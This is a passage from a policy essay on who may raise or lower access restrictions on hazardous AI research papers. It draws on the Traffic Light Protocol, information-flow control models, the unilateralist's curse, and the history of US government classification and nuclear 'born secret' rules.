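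| The NSA's review of papers, from 1981 | The author, before the committee of five or by publishing anyway | The NSA, before the same committee, whose opinion bound nobody |
| A secrecy order on a patent application | The applicant, to the Secretary of Commerce | Nobody |
| A university's decision under the 2014 biology policy | The researcher, through an internal appeal | The funding agency, by withholding money |
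| A decision by the Alignment Journal | The author, to the full board of senior editors | Nobody, since the paper is already public |
| The Commerce letter of June 2026 | Anthropic, mainly by negotiating | Nobody had a formal appeal |
| A report under filtered transparency | Neither government, if the other refuses | Either government, by refusing approval |

Authors had the strongest position when the outside party could only advise. Fouchier and Kawaoka had no right to a second review, but the government needed their cooperation, so it sent their revised papers back to the board.

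A formal right of appeal may give scientists little protection when a government can compel them to comply. Erasmus Medical Center went to court over Fouchier's export licence, although he had already received it, because it wanted a ruling on whether scientists needed one at all. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without answering the question, reasoning that someone who has been given a licence has nothing left to contest. Another Dutch virologist with a dangerous manuscript would have to bring a new case to get an answer.

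Anthropic's dispute also ended before any court settled the law. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual US court review of agency decisions, so challengers must rely on narrower arguments, such as that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter on such grounds. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

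Readers have the fewest rights. In 2012, a scientist monitoring bird flu in Vietnam could not have asked the American board to reconsider its advice, though the omitted mutations might have mattered more to her than to anyone in Washington. The Alignment Journal may let a member of its advisory board act as an ombudsman to hear complaints against its editors. None of the other cases comes as close to giving outsiders a way to object, but the ombudsman would deal with the editors' conduct while the paper stayed online.

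## Rules that let a level rise but not fall

Under most of the arrangements so far, somebody can lower a paper's access level, even if it takes a unanimous vote at Conjecture or a second meeting of an advisory board. A one-way rule takes this power away from one party, or from everyone. At least four such rules are possible:

- Authors may raise the level of their own work but not lower it.
- Any author, reviewer, custodian or agency may raise a level, but only one or two of them may lower it.
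- A new work inherits the highest level of any source it draws on.
- People who receive restricted material may not share it more widely than the source allows.

A limited search found no scheme for AI research papers with any of these rules, so for now they are design options. Navaie's committee has to name a date or condition for considering broader release, and the panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose can open evidence it finds harmless. Conjecture came closest, because it made projects much easier to restrict than to open.

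People can also create a one-way rule by accident, by writing a procedure for restricting a paper but none for releasing it. Every restriction then lasts until somebody claims the authority to end it. The arrangement for the restricted protein-design data is close to this, since nobody has published who may lower the data's tiers.

### The case for one-way rules

One-way rules are simple. A clerk who knows nothing about machine learning could apply inheritance by looking up the level of each source and writing down the highest. If the hospital team may not post its fraud program, inheritance also bars it from posting a survey with the program pasted into the appendix.

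These rules also require little trust in the people who change levels. If an author can restrict her work but not release it, no employer or journalist can talk her into releasing it early. If anyone may raise a level, a stranger who notices that two papers are harmless separately but dangerous together can raise the papers' levels.

Limiting what recipients may do with information can increase sharing. For example, a company that has found a flaw in its own software will tell more people if it is fairly sure they won't tell everyone else.

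People also defend one-way rules by arguing that a restriction is easier to reverse than a release. This is a good reason to make levels easy to raise, but a poor reason to forbid lowering them, because a mistaken restriction would then be as permanent as a mistaken release.

### What recipients may do under the Traffic Light Protocol

The best-known limit on recipients comes from FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyber-attacks. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, whoever shares a piece of sensitive information marks it with one of four labels. According to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, version 2.0 has been the current one since August 2022. Its labels determine who may see the information:

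- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. At a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER is for people who need to know, within the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

Suppose the hospital team sends its program to a company that builds email filters and marks it TLP:AMBER. The company's engineers can study the program, and the company can tell its customers what they need to know to protect themselves. If a competitor asks for a copy, the company needs the team's explicit permission to share it. The company must also follow any further restrictions the team adds.

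The company therefore can't widen access itself, but it knows it can ask the team to do so. This makes the protocol much less dangerous than a rule that lets nobody lower a level.

The rule works only if the source is still there to answer. FIRST doesn't set an expiry date for labels or say who acts for a source that has closed down. This may matter little for a warning about a software flaw, which loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix. But a research method can stay useful for ten years, and by then the doctoral student who sent it may have left the field.

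FIRST describes the protocol as "not a formal classification scheme" and doesn't intend its labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a public university that borrows them might still have to release a TLP:AMBER document requested under such a law. Unless the source defines "community", TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the cybersecurity and defence community, which is probably not the audience an AI safety researcher intends.

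### How inheritance spreads a restriction

Inheritance has a much larger effect on surveys than on papers with one source, because surveys draw on many. If each of *n* sources independently has a probability *q* of carrying a restriction, the chance that a work based on all of them inherits at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a survey covers 20 papers, each with a 5% chance of restriction, the probability that it inherits a restriction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Figures in this discussion are illustrative unless a source is given.) Fourteen papers are enough to make restriction more likely than not. A textbook chapter based on five such surveys, with no papers in common, would draw on 100 papers and have about a 99% chance of inheriting a restriction.

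Restricted papers would probably cluster, which changes the result. Suppose they all belong to one dangerous specialty that makes up a tenth of the field, and half of its papers are restricted. The overall rate is still 5%, but now only about a tenth of surveys inherit a restriction, including practically every survey of that specialty. Newcomers who wanted to work on defences would have no open overview of the subject to read.

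"Highest level" is also ambiguous when two sources carry different kinds of restriction. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning addressed this problem in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) by describing the levels as a lattice, a set in which any two levels have a least upper bound. This bound is the least restrictive level that still respects both. On a single scale from public to top secret, it is the higher of the two. Denning also considered a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Neither medical nor financial is higher than the other, so a file that combines them may flow only to places cleared for both.

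If the hospital team shares its dataset only with university researchers and its program only with filter companies, a paper that reproduces parts of both could go only to someone who meets both conditions, and there may be no such person. Inheritance can therefore give a work a stricter level than anyone chose for any of its parts.

Computer scientists call the general problem label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied it in groups of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and remember what they have seen. A system can keep such agents from leaking secrets by labeling sensitive data, passing the label on to everything the data touches, and blocking risky actions by any agent that carries the label. Over time, most agents may carry the label, and the system then blocks harmless work.

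Gregory and colleagues simulated this without running a language model. In most experiments they generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 steps each, divided the steps among the agents and marked some steps as sensitive. They counted how many steps introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps under the label was about 5 percentage points higher when every message went through a central coordinator than when the agents were connected directly, and about 3 points higher when they were connected in a ring. Using more agents reduced the spread but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive steps to a few particular agents also helped.

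They concluded that no arrangement could fully prevent the loss, and that such systems also need a way to lower labels. Part of this conclusion followed from the setup, since no label in the simulation could fall. The more informative result is how much good design helped. A research group could apply the same design by giving restricted material to two or three people instead of discussing it at the weekly meeting. After such a discussion, everyone's next paper might arguably draw on the material.

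### Restricting only what a source influenced

The obvious fix is to let a work inherit an access level only from sources that affected its content. A survey that cites the hospital study only for its main result, which is public, uses nothing from the restricted program.

It is often hard to tell which inputs influenced a model's output. If a researcher asks a language model to draft a survey from twenty papers, any sentence of the draft may depend on any of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem and concludes that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the combined labels of all the inputs.

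At least one way around this looks promising. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identified which inputs had influenced a model's answer and then generated the answer again from those inputs alone. The new answer was about as useful as the old one and could carry a less restrictive label. Survey writers could do something similar by giving the open papers to a colleague who has never read the restricted one and asking her to write the disputed chapter. If she reaches the same conclusions, the chapter doesn't need to inherit the restricted paper's access level.

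A rule about influence has to cover omissions as well as copied text. Denning showed that a program can reveal a secret through a step it doesn't take. If a program sets *b* to zero whenever a secret number *a* is zero, anyone who sees that *b* is still non-zero learns that *a* isn't zero. Similarly, suppose a survey recommends nine of the ten common email filters, and its authors are known to have seen the fraud program. A fraudster can guess which filter to attack, even though the survey doesn't mention the program.

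Denning also described computer systems in which a file's level never fell, even if someone replaced everything in the file with less sensitive material. Researchers could easily repeat this mistake by raising a draft's level when someone pastes in a restricted paragraph and leaving it there after a co-author deletes the paragraph. At least one mechanism Denning reviewed avoided this by letting the level fall when the contents changed. For a paper, it would be enough to base the level on the final version rather than on everything earlier drafts contained.

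### How a small annual rate adds up

Even if papers did not inherit access levels from other papers, a one-way rule could gradually close a field's literature. If a fixed collection starts out open, and each year reviewers raise the level of 4% of the papers still open and nobody lowers any, the restricted share after *t* years is 1 − 0.96ᵗ. That is about a third after ten years and half after seventeen, and it approaches 100%. This can happen even if each decision looks reasonable and nobody decides to close the whole collection.

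If somebody also lowers the level of 12% of the restricted papers each year, the restricted share, *s*, settles where as many papers become restricted as stop being restricted. This happens when 0.04(1 − *s*) = 0.12*s*, so *s* is 25%. The average restriction then lasts a little over eight years. A review date is one way to make sure that somebody lowers the levels. The correct share depends on how many of the papers are dangerous, so it may not be 25%, but the restricted share at least stops growing.

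Growth in a real literature can hide the problem. Suppose again that nobody ever lowers a level, but the field grows by 12% a year and all new papers start open. The restricted share settles at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12), which is also 25%. An official who looked only at the share would think the two systems equally healthy, although in one of them no restricted paper ever becomes open again. It would be more useful to track how many restrictions end each year and how old the remaining ones are.

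The model also treats every paper alike. In practice, reviewers might restrict the most worrying papers early and then find less to object to, so the annual rate could fall. It could also rise if reviewers compared each new paper with a growing list of restricted ones and saw more similarities. The long history of government secrecy provides some evidence about how often people restrict too much, but there is hardly any such evidence from AI research.

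### How many people should be able to object

The 4% in the drift model depends heavily on how many people can raise a level on their own. Suppose ten reviewers judge every paper independently. Each wrongly objects to a harmless paper 5% of the time and spots a harmful one 30% of the time. Even good reviewers can miss this many harmful papers because hazards can be subtle. The share of harmless papers restricted and the share of harmful ones caught both vary greatly with the number of objections needed to restrict a paper.

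| Objections needed | Harmless papers restricted | Harmful papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% |
| Two | 9% | 85% |
| Three | 1% | 62% |
| Six (a majority) | Almost none | 5% |

The figures in the top row come from the same formula as the survey figures: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 40%, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 97%. The formula for two objections also subtracts the chance that exactly one reviewer objects.

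Whether to require a second objection depends on how rare harmful papers are and how much damage they do. If 10 of 1,000 papers are harmful, requiring two objections instead of one would save about 312 harmless papers from restriction and let through about 1.2 more harmful ones. Requiring only one is better only if letting through a harmful paper is more than about 260 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. That might easily be true of instructions that could start a pandemic, but it probably isn't true of a program that writes fraudulent emails, which a competent programmer could rebuild in a few weeks.

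The calculation also depends on how long a wrongful restriction lasts. If someone corrects each mistake within a week, a single objection does very little harm. If nobody may lower the level, the 40% of harmless papers restricted by mistake stay restricted, and equally skilled reviewers do far more harm.

### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows about it.

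They argue that this will happen too often even if everyone means well. Suppose that *N* people can each release something on their own, and each estimates how much good the release would do. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the release would really be harmful, there is some probability *p* that a given person wrongly thinks it beneficial. The release happens if even the most optimistic person thinks it beneficial, and the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as *N* grows.

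The effect is strong even in small groups. Bostrom and colleagues measure value in units of the typical error (one standard deviation) and assume the errors follow a bell curve. If the true value is −1, a single person would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The individuals needn't be selfish or biased towards publishing, so replacing them with more virtuous people would not help.

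The reverse happens when any member of a group can stop something. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he stayed dead. They also mention the veto that each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council holds.

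A rule that anyone may raise a paper's restriction level but few may lower it replaces the risk of too much release with the risk of too little. Both risks are forms of the unilateralist's curse: four authors who can each post a program are likely to release too much, while ten reviewers who can each restrict it are likely to release too little. The rule may be worthwhile because release is harder to undo than restriction. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is milder when others can reverse an action, although the two sides may then waste effort undoing each other's decisions. A one-way rule gives up this advantage by preventing reversal.

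"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several ways for a group to escape the curse. Members who can talk to each other can pool what they know, though for a hazardous paper this may spread the information they are worried about. They can agree to follow an existing institution, such as the 2003 agreement among journal editors to screen dangerous papers. They can also take a majority vote or let one person decide, which removes the bias even if they choose that person by an arbitrary trait such as height.

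A majority vote does well in their model, because the middle estimate in a group is usually close to the truth when errors are as likely to be too high as too low. But it catches only 5% of harmful papers for the ten reviewers in the table, because each reviewer misses a hazard 70% of the time and a majority nearly always misses it too. Voting helps when most people are more likely to be right than wrong. When only someone with unusual knowledge can see a danger, the group should listen to that person, which is the best argument for letting a single objection decide.

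A vote among those able to act may also leave out millions of people whom the decision affects, as Bostrom and colleagues note. In a vote among reviewers, nobody would speak for the company that needs the program to improve its filter, or for the hospital employee who might lose her savings.

A reviewer who has to decide alone can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Under a single-objection rule, her objection only matters when nobody else objects. So before objecting, she should assume that the other reviewers have read the paper and found no problem, and ask whether she would still be worried. She should object if she has noticed something the others probably lack the background to see, but probably not if she is only more nervous than they are. If the rule requires two objections, she can object more freely.

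Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that people who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember. They also concede that if a group already discourages people from acting alone, a further push towards conformity makes things worse. An AI laboratory where everyone is afraid to publish may need a rule that makes release easier.

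### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but real reviewers often read the same threat reports, attend the same conferences and work for the same employer. If all ten always agreed, they would perform no differently from a single reviewer, restricting 5% of harmless papers and catching 30% of harmful ones, however many objections the rule required.

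An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the ten reviewers think alike on half of all papers and judge the other half independently. If one objection is enough to restrict a paper, they restrict about 23% of harmless papers, down from 40%, but only 64% of harmful ones, down from 97%. Shared thinking weakens the curse but also removes much of the benefit of having ten reviewers.

Panel designers should therefore consider how much members differ as well as how many there are. Three reviewers with different training, say in fraud, machine learning and hospital administration, may catch more problems than ten machine-learning researchers. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues expect majority voting to reduce a group's bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent. If every member of a company's panel would lose money from publication, a vote would just reflect that shared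 interest.

### Giving each restriction an owner

Inheritance has another weakness that better reviewers can't fix. Taken literally, the rule would restrict the hospital team's own article, because the article's main result comes from the restricted dataset. The team could publish results from that data only if someone were allowed to give the article a lower access level than the dataset.

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a way to loosen restrictions on data in computer programs while results still inherit the restrictions of the data used to produce them. Each result has a label that lists the owners of that data and the readers each owner accepts. Only readers whom every owner accepts can see the result. Each owner may add readers to its own list or give up its claim entirely, but can't change another owner's list or claim.

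Suppose a survey uses the hospital team's dataset, which the team shares with universities and filter companies, and a bank's fraud records, which the bank shares with universities and the police, so only universities can read the survey. If the bank later opens its records to everyone, the bank's part of the survey's label disappears and the filter companies can read the survey too. With a single inherited level, somebody would have to work out years afterwards why the survey was restricted and whether the reason still applied.

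Myers and Liskov illustrate the system with a medical study. Patients trust a small program to remove names and other identifying details from their records and pass the rest to researchers. The researchers then run the data through another company's statistics software, which can read the data but can't pass it on. Finally, they publish the results, which is acceptable if there are so many patients that no reader can identify one. Four times in this process, the owner of a restriction or someone acting for the owner loosens it.

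In this system, anyone may tighten a label without permission, though few may loosen one, but tightening only creates a new, more restricted copy. The same people can still read the original, so a cautious user can restrict his own copy as much as he likes without locking anyone else out. An access scheme for papers could give ordinary readers the same power and let only people who are accountable for their decisions restrict the original.

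Like Conjecture's unanimity rule, the system can get stuck. Every owner has to agree before the public can see a combined work, and an owner that has gone bankrupt will never agree. Myers and Liskov let one party act for another, so the hospital team could name a successor when it first restricts the dataset. If the team no longer exists, the successor could decide in its place.

Owner-specific labels also take a lot of work. In their later *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov acknowledged that controlling the flow of information "has been difficult to put into practice". A computer can keep track of dozens of owners and readers, but people writing a survey would have to do it in a spreadsheet. For most papers, it might be enough to record who imposed each restriction and why.

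### Keeping attackers away from the decision

A rule must do more than name who may lower a level, because other people can influence that person. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, proposed a stricter test for computer programs. (Computer scientists use "declassification" for any lowering of a label, not only a government's.) A release is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything, so an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

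Suppose the hospital team has promised to release its fraud program once another group publishes an equally good one, because the secret would then be out anyway. A fraudster could trigger the release by posting a clumsy program and claiming that it works just as well. If a friend in the hospital could add the list of employees to the folder before it went online, the fraudster would also affect what the team released.

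Myers and colleagues recognised that their test is too strict for many useful systems, because outsiders sometimes ought to have an influence. Outsiders include critics who show that a restriction is pointless. Their solution is to let a trusted part of the program approve information from an untrusted source, which can then count towards a release. In the example, the team could test the posted program on the same filters before deciding whether it is really as good, so the fraudster could prompt a test but not choose its result.

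Small releases need the same care, because an attacker can combine them. If a rule lets anyone request any four digits of a sixteen-digit card number, four requests can reveal the whole number. A custodian who lowers the level of one table this year and another next year should therefore check what a reader could learn from the two together.

Myers and colleagues were concerned only with releases, but someone with a stake in a study can also abuse the power to restrict access. The lead author who restricted access to the hospital dataset to hide a mistake decided both what to withhold and whether to withhold it. Under a comparable test for restrictions, she could still take the dataset offline within minutes if she thought it was dangerous, but someone with no stake in the study would decide whether it stayed offline.

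## What government classification shows about one-way rules

AI research has no long record of access levels to study, but the US government does. President Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classifying official secrets in March 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents replaced it several times. *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the current rules. They still apply, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, an August 2026 post by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.

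These written rules are not one-way, because officials in doubt must choose openness and almost every secret has an end date. In practice, though, officials classify information far more easily than they declassify it, and most of the reasons would also apply to a scheme for research papers.

### How a document becomes secret

Officials may mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

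Only some officials may make the first decision to keep a piece of information secret, which Obama's order calls original classification. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and people given the power by written delegation. Agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The document must show who made the decision, a short reason for it, and when the secrecy ends. Navaie's committee would have to supply much the same information for a restricted paper. Officials may not use secrecy to hide law-breaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

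An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure which level it needs must choose the lower one. These rules apply only when the official has doubts, so they don't constrain an official who feels certain. Nobody can enforce them in court, because under the order they create no rights that a judge could review.

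People without this power can still impose a restriction for a short time. If a contractor or a scientist with a federal grant produces something that she thinks needs secrecy, she must protect it as if it were already secret and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This resembles a rule that anyone may restrict a paper but only a few may open it, except that someone with authority has to look at the restriction within a month. (The order doesn't say what happens if the agency misses the deadline.)

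Most secret documents are produced by reusing material that is already secret. Anyone who quotes or summarises secret material must copy its markings into the new document, and people with a security clearance can generally do this without further authority. The order calls this derivative classification. If an analyst writes a briefing from three secret reports whose secrecy ends in 2030, 2034 and 2047, her briefing stays secret until 2047, and she must include a list of the three reports. Staff can also take markings from a classification guide, in which an agency sets out in advance which kinds of information are secret and for how long. Agencies were using more than two thousand guides when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

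Under derivative classification, a document that uses classified information inherits its restriction, but the order limits how far the restriction spreads. Each document must show which portions are classified. If these make up only a small part, the writer should put them in a separate addendum where practical. A colleague can then quote the unclassified paragraphs freely. Survey authors could prevent much of the unnecessary spread of restrictions in the same way, by marking restricted passages instead of whole papers.

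### Who may end the secrecy

The official who classified a document may declassify it if she still holds the same post. Her successor, a supervisor or someone delegated the authority to declassify may also do so. If the agency has closed and has no successor, the agency that holds its records may declassify them after consulting others with an interest in them.

Many secrets also expire without a further decision. The usual classification period is ten years, and an official can choose up to 25. In fiscal 2011, agencies chose ten years or less in 70% of original decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Records of lasting historical value open automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anybody has reviewed them.

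Agencies can claim exemptions for nine kinds of information, such as the identity of an informant or anything that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records are due to open after 50 years. Most of the rest are due to open after 75 years, unless an appeals panel approves a longer period.

Under automatic declassification, an old record loses its classified status if the agency forgets about it, whereas a restricted dataset stays closed if its custodian does the same.

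Reclassifying a document after its official release is deliberately hard. The head of the agency must personally approve it in writing, document by document, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing attention to it. The second condition would rule out most papers that have been online for a day.

People with authorised access to a secret are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification if they think it is wrong, whether they want more secrecy or less. The agency must offer them a review by an impartial official or panel, and may not punish them for the challenge. If they lose, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments and the White House. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document they can identify, and appeal to the same panel. For six years, intelligence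 agencies could veto the panel's decisions to declassify material. The Federation of American Scientists listed the removal of that veto among the outstanding features of Obama's order.

### What the figures show

The Information Security Oversight Office's 2024 report gives no total for secrets created or pages opened. For fiscal 2016, infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017) gives 39,240 original classification decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, a ratio of about 1,400 derivative decisions to each original one. Figures in the office's *Report to the President 2004* put the ratio at about 44 to one in 2004.

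Some of the increase may come from how agencies count email. In 2024 inspectors visited an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were replies or forwarded messages. Still, limiting who may make original classification decisions seems to have had little effect on the volume of secret documents. The number of people with that authority fell from 4,007 in 2004 to 1,661 in 2024, but people without it were creating most of the documents. A research institution could make the same mistake by choosing its review panel carefully and then letting everyone copy the panel's labels unchecked.

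Agencies also declassify a lot of material. In fiscal 2016 they reviewed 102,172,703 pages and declassified 43,943,600 of them, or 43%. The share had been 42% the year before, according to the totals in infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). These figures don't show whether the stock of secrets is growing, because agencies count classification in decisions and declassification in pages. The figures also don't show how much of the secrecy was unnecessary, since a military plan can be dangerous to release when it is new and harmless 25 years later.

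In 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office inspected the markings on 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the documents. The most common problem was that the writer had used several sources without listing them. Without that list, a later reviewer can't easily find out why the document is classified or whether the reason still holds. Eight of the nine classification guides the office examined also had faults. It inspected too few agencies to support a figure for the whole government.

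Challenges from people inside the system rarely reach the appeals panel. In 2024 it decided one, from somebody at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the agency's decision but told it exactly how to mark the portions. (Agencies settle other challenges themselves, so the total is probably higher.)

The panel also decided 14 appeals that began with requests for declassification. These covered 33 documents, and the panel declassified 20 completely and six in part. People tend to appeal when they have some reason to expect success, so we can't infer from this result how many secrets in general should be open. But it does show that reviewers outside the agency overturn many refusals.

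Few people get that second look soon. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. During the year the panel received 34 new appeals and disposed of 58, most because they were invalid or the person had withdrawn. At that rate, it would need about fifty years to clear the backlog. One of the cases it decided concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the file number suggests the appeal dated from 2014.

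### Why officials restrict too much

In 2011 Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, blamed overclassification largely on officials' incentives. An official who reveals a real secret may lose her clearance or her job, or go to prison, but one who marks a harmless document secret will almost certainly face no penalty. Marking a document secret also takes less time than deciding whether it should be, and secrecy can hide mistakes.

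Goitein and Shapiro cited estimates by current and former officials that between half and nine-tenths of classified material could safely be made public. These estimates are impressions rather than audit results, but they are notable because they come from people who worked with the secrets.

Obama's order provides for sanctions, up to dismissal, against anyone who knowingly, wilfully or negligently discloses a secret or wrongly classifies information. But a leak is more likely to come to light, because it appears in the newspapers, while a needless secret mostly harms people who don't know what is being withheld.

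Congress also tried to change officials' behaviour with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which became law in October 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). In August 2025 the oversight office's director still reported "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" to the president.

Goitein and Shapiro wanted officials to explain each decision in writing, and auditors to check samples and penalise people who repeatedly overclassified. They also proposed protecting staff who left something unmarked in good faith, and giving small rewards for successful challenges. Navaie's rule that committee members sign restrictions but not releases could lead to the opposite problem of restricting too few papers.

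Defenders of official caution reply that a junior official can't know what a foreign intelligence service has already worked out, so she can't tell which detail would let it infer the rest. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1985, in *CIA v. Sims*. It let the CIA withhold the names of academics who had worked on MKULTRA, a secret programme that included drug experiments on people without their consent. The argument has merit, but an agency could use it to withhold almost anything, and secrecy about MKULTRA had also protected the CIA from blame.

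Defenders can also point to secrets that probably mattered. In 1940 physicists outside Germany began to withhold papers on nuclear fission at the urging of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. One unpublished paper showed that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for use in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the Oak Ridge historian Arvin Quist, who thought that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the paper. This secrecy was voluntary, and it kept a few specific results from an identifiable rival during a war.

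Punishing a leak more heavily than a needless restriction is justified, because a leak can get an informant killed. But needless restriction should still carry some penalty, because otherwise an official deciding whether to restrict something has no reason to consider how likely it is that the restriction is unnecessary.

### Nuclear research that is secret from the start

Information ordinarily becomes classified when someone decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 removed that step for nuclear research by creating the category Restricted Data. As quoted by Mark and Scher, the definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. Anything that fits the definition is "born secret" and stays secret until an official removes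 it from the category.

Restricted Data includes private and academic work. A physicist working alone with her own money could therefore have an idea she may not publish, even though nobody in government has seen it. The idea also wouldn't be declassified automatically after 25 years, because Obama's order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

Under this rule, nuclear data stays closed if officials are too busy to review it, whereas ordinary old records may open by default. The advantage is that the law doesn't depend on anyone spotting a dangerous result before its author posts it.

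Even so, Congress had to make it easier to lower the restriction. In 1954 it replaced the Act with a version that let companies use nuclear research, because it wanted a civilian power industry. It also loosened the test for release from whether publication would "adversely affect" the country's security to whether it would create an "undue risk". Under the new Act, officials also had to encourage the exchange of ideas and criticism that science needs. The Department of Energy keeps a running list of what the government has released since 1946.

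Courts have tested the rule directly only once. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge blocked it at the government's request. Before a higher court could rule, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. Automatic secrecy, even backed by a court order, was of little use once an outsider had printed similar material.

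### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, though one who obeys can claim compensation. The cryptographer George Davida received one of these orders, and his university protested in 1978.

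Each order lasts at most a year in peacetime, but the agency can renew it as often as it likes. The law therefore has a review date, which many proposals for AI research lack, but this doesn't seem to have stopped orders from accumulating. The number in force rose from a little over 5,100 in 2010 to about 6,000 in the early 2020s. In a typical year the office imposes more orders than the few dozen it rescinds.

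Some of the older inventions may still be dangerous, and outsiders can't check. But the agency that wanted the secrecy also reviews the order, and renewing it is probably easier than defending a release. A review date is more effective if a different body conducts the review, or if the restriction expires unless someone renews it.

An AI company can stay outside this law by not applying for a patent. It can keep a training method as a trade secret, or publish it.

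### Proposals to classify AI research

No existing law gives the US government a general power to classify AI research, according to Mark and Scher. Obama's order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Most leading AI research belongs to companies. (For unclassified fundamental research that the government pays for, NSDD-189 adds its own limits.)

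Mark and Scher consider whether Congress could pass a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Scher works at MIRI, an institute that kept much of its research closed for fear of speeding up AI. They call classification a sound policy but don't say it should take priority over others. They focus on whether it would survive in court.

The main obstacle is the constitutional protection of speech. American judges presume that a court order forbidding publication, known as a "prior restraint", is unlawful. The government failed to overcome that presumption in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It had already classified the papers, but classification alone was not enough to stop newspapers from publishing them.

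In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government could not produce evidence about AI comparable to its evidence about the bomb. More recent evidence might persuade a judge in a particular case, but it would have to concern the paper in question, because a general fear of advanced AI would not show that the paper would do immediate harm.

They expect First Amendment protection to differ between artefacts. It probably covers algorithms, because engineers discuss them with each other, and academic work has the strongest claim to protection. Model weights are closer to instructions for a machine and are probably not protected. If they are right, the government could most easily restrict model weights, which many companies already keep private, and would have the most difficulty restricting published articles.

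A law would also have to work quickly. A major new federal regulation can need 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. That is seven or eight months, not counting the time to write it, and the techniques it describes could be out of date by then. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process. But public comment is one of the few chances researchers have to say that a definition is too broad, so the exemption would need to come with some other check.

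Congress could copy some parts of the nuclear model, such as defining a category in advance that includes private and academic work, and the 1954 duty to release what no longer poses an undue risk. But the category would be much harder to define for AI, because a bomb design has few peaceful uses, while a method that halves the cost of training a model can help a company build a better tumour scanner or a better hacking tool. A law that covered only instructions for obvious misuse would miss the general advances that worry MIRI, but covering those advances too would make much of an ordinary industry's work secret.

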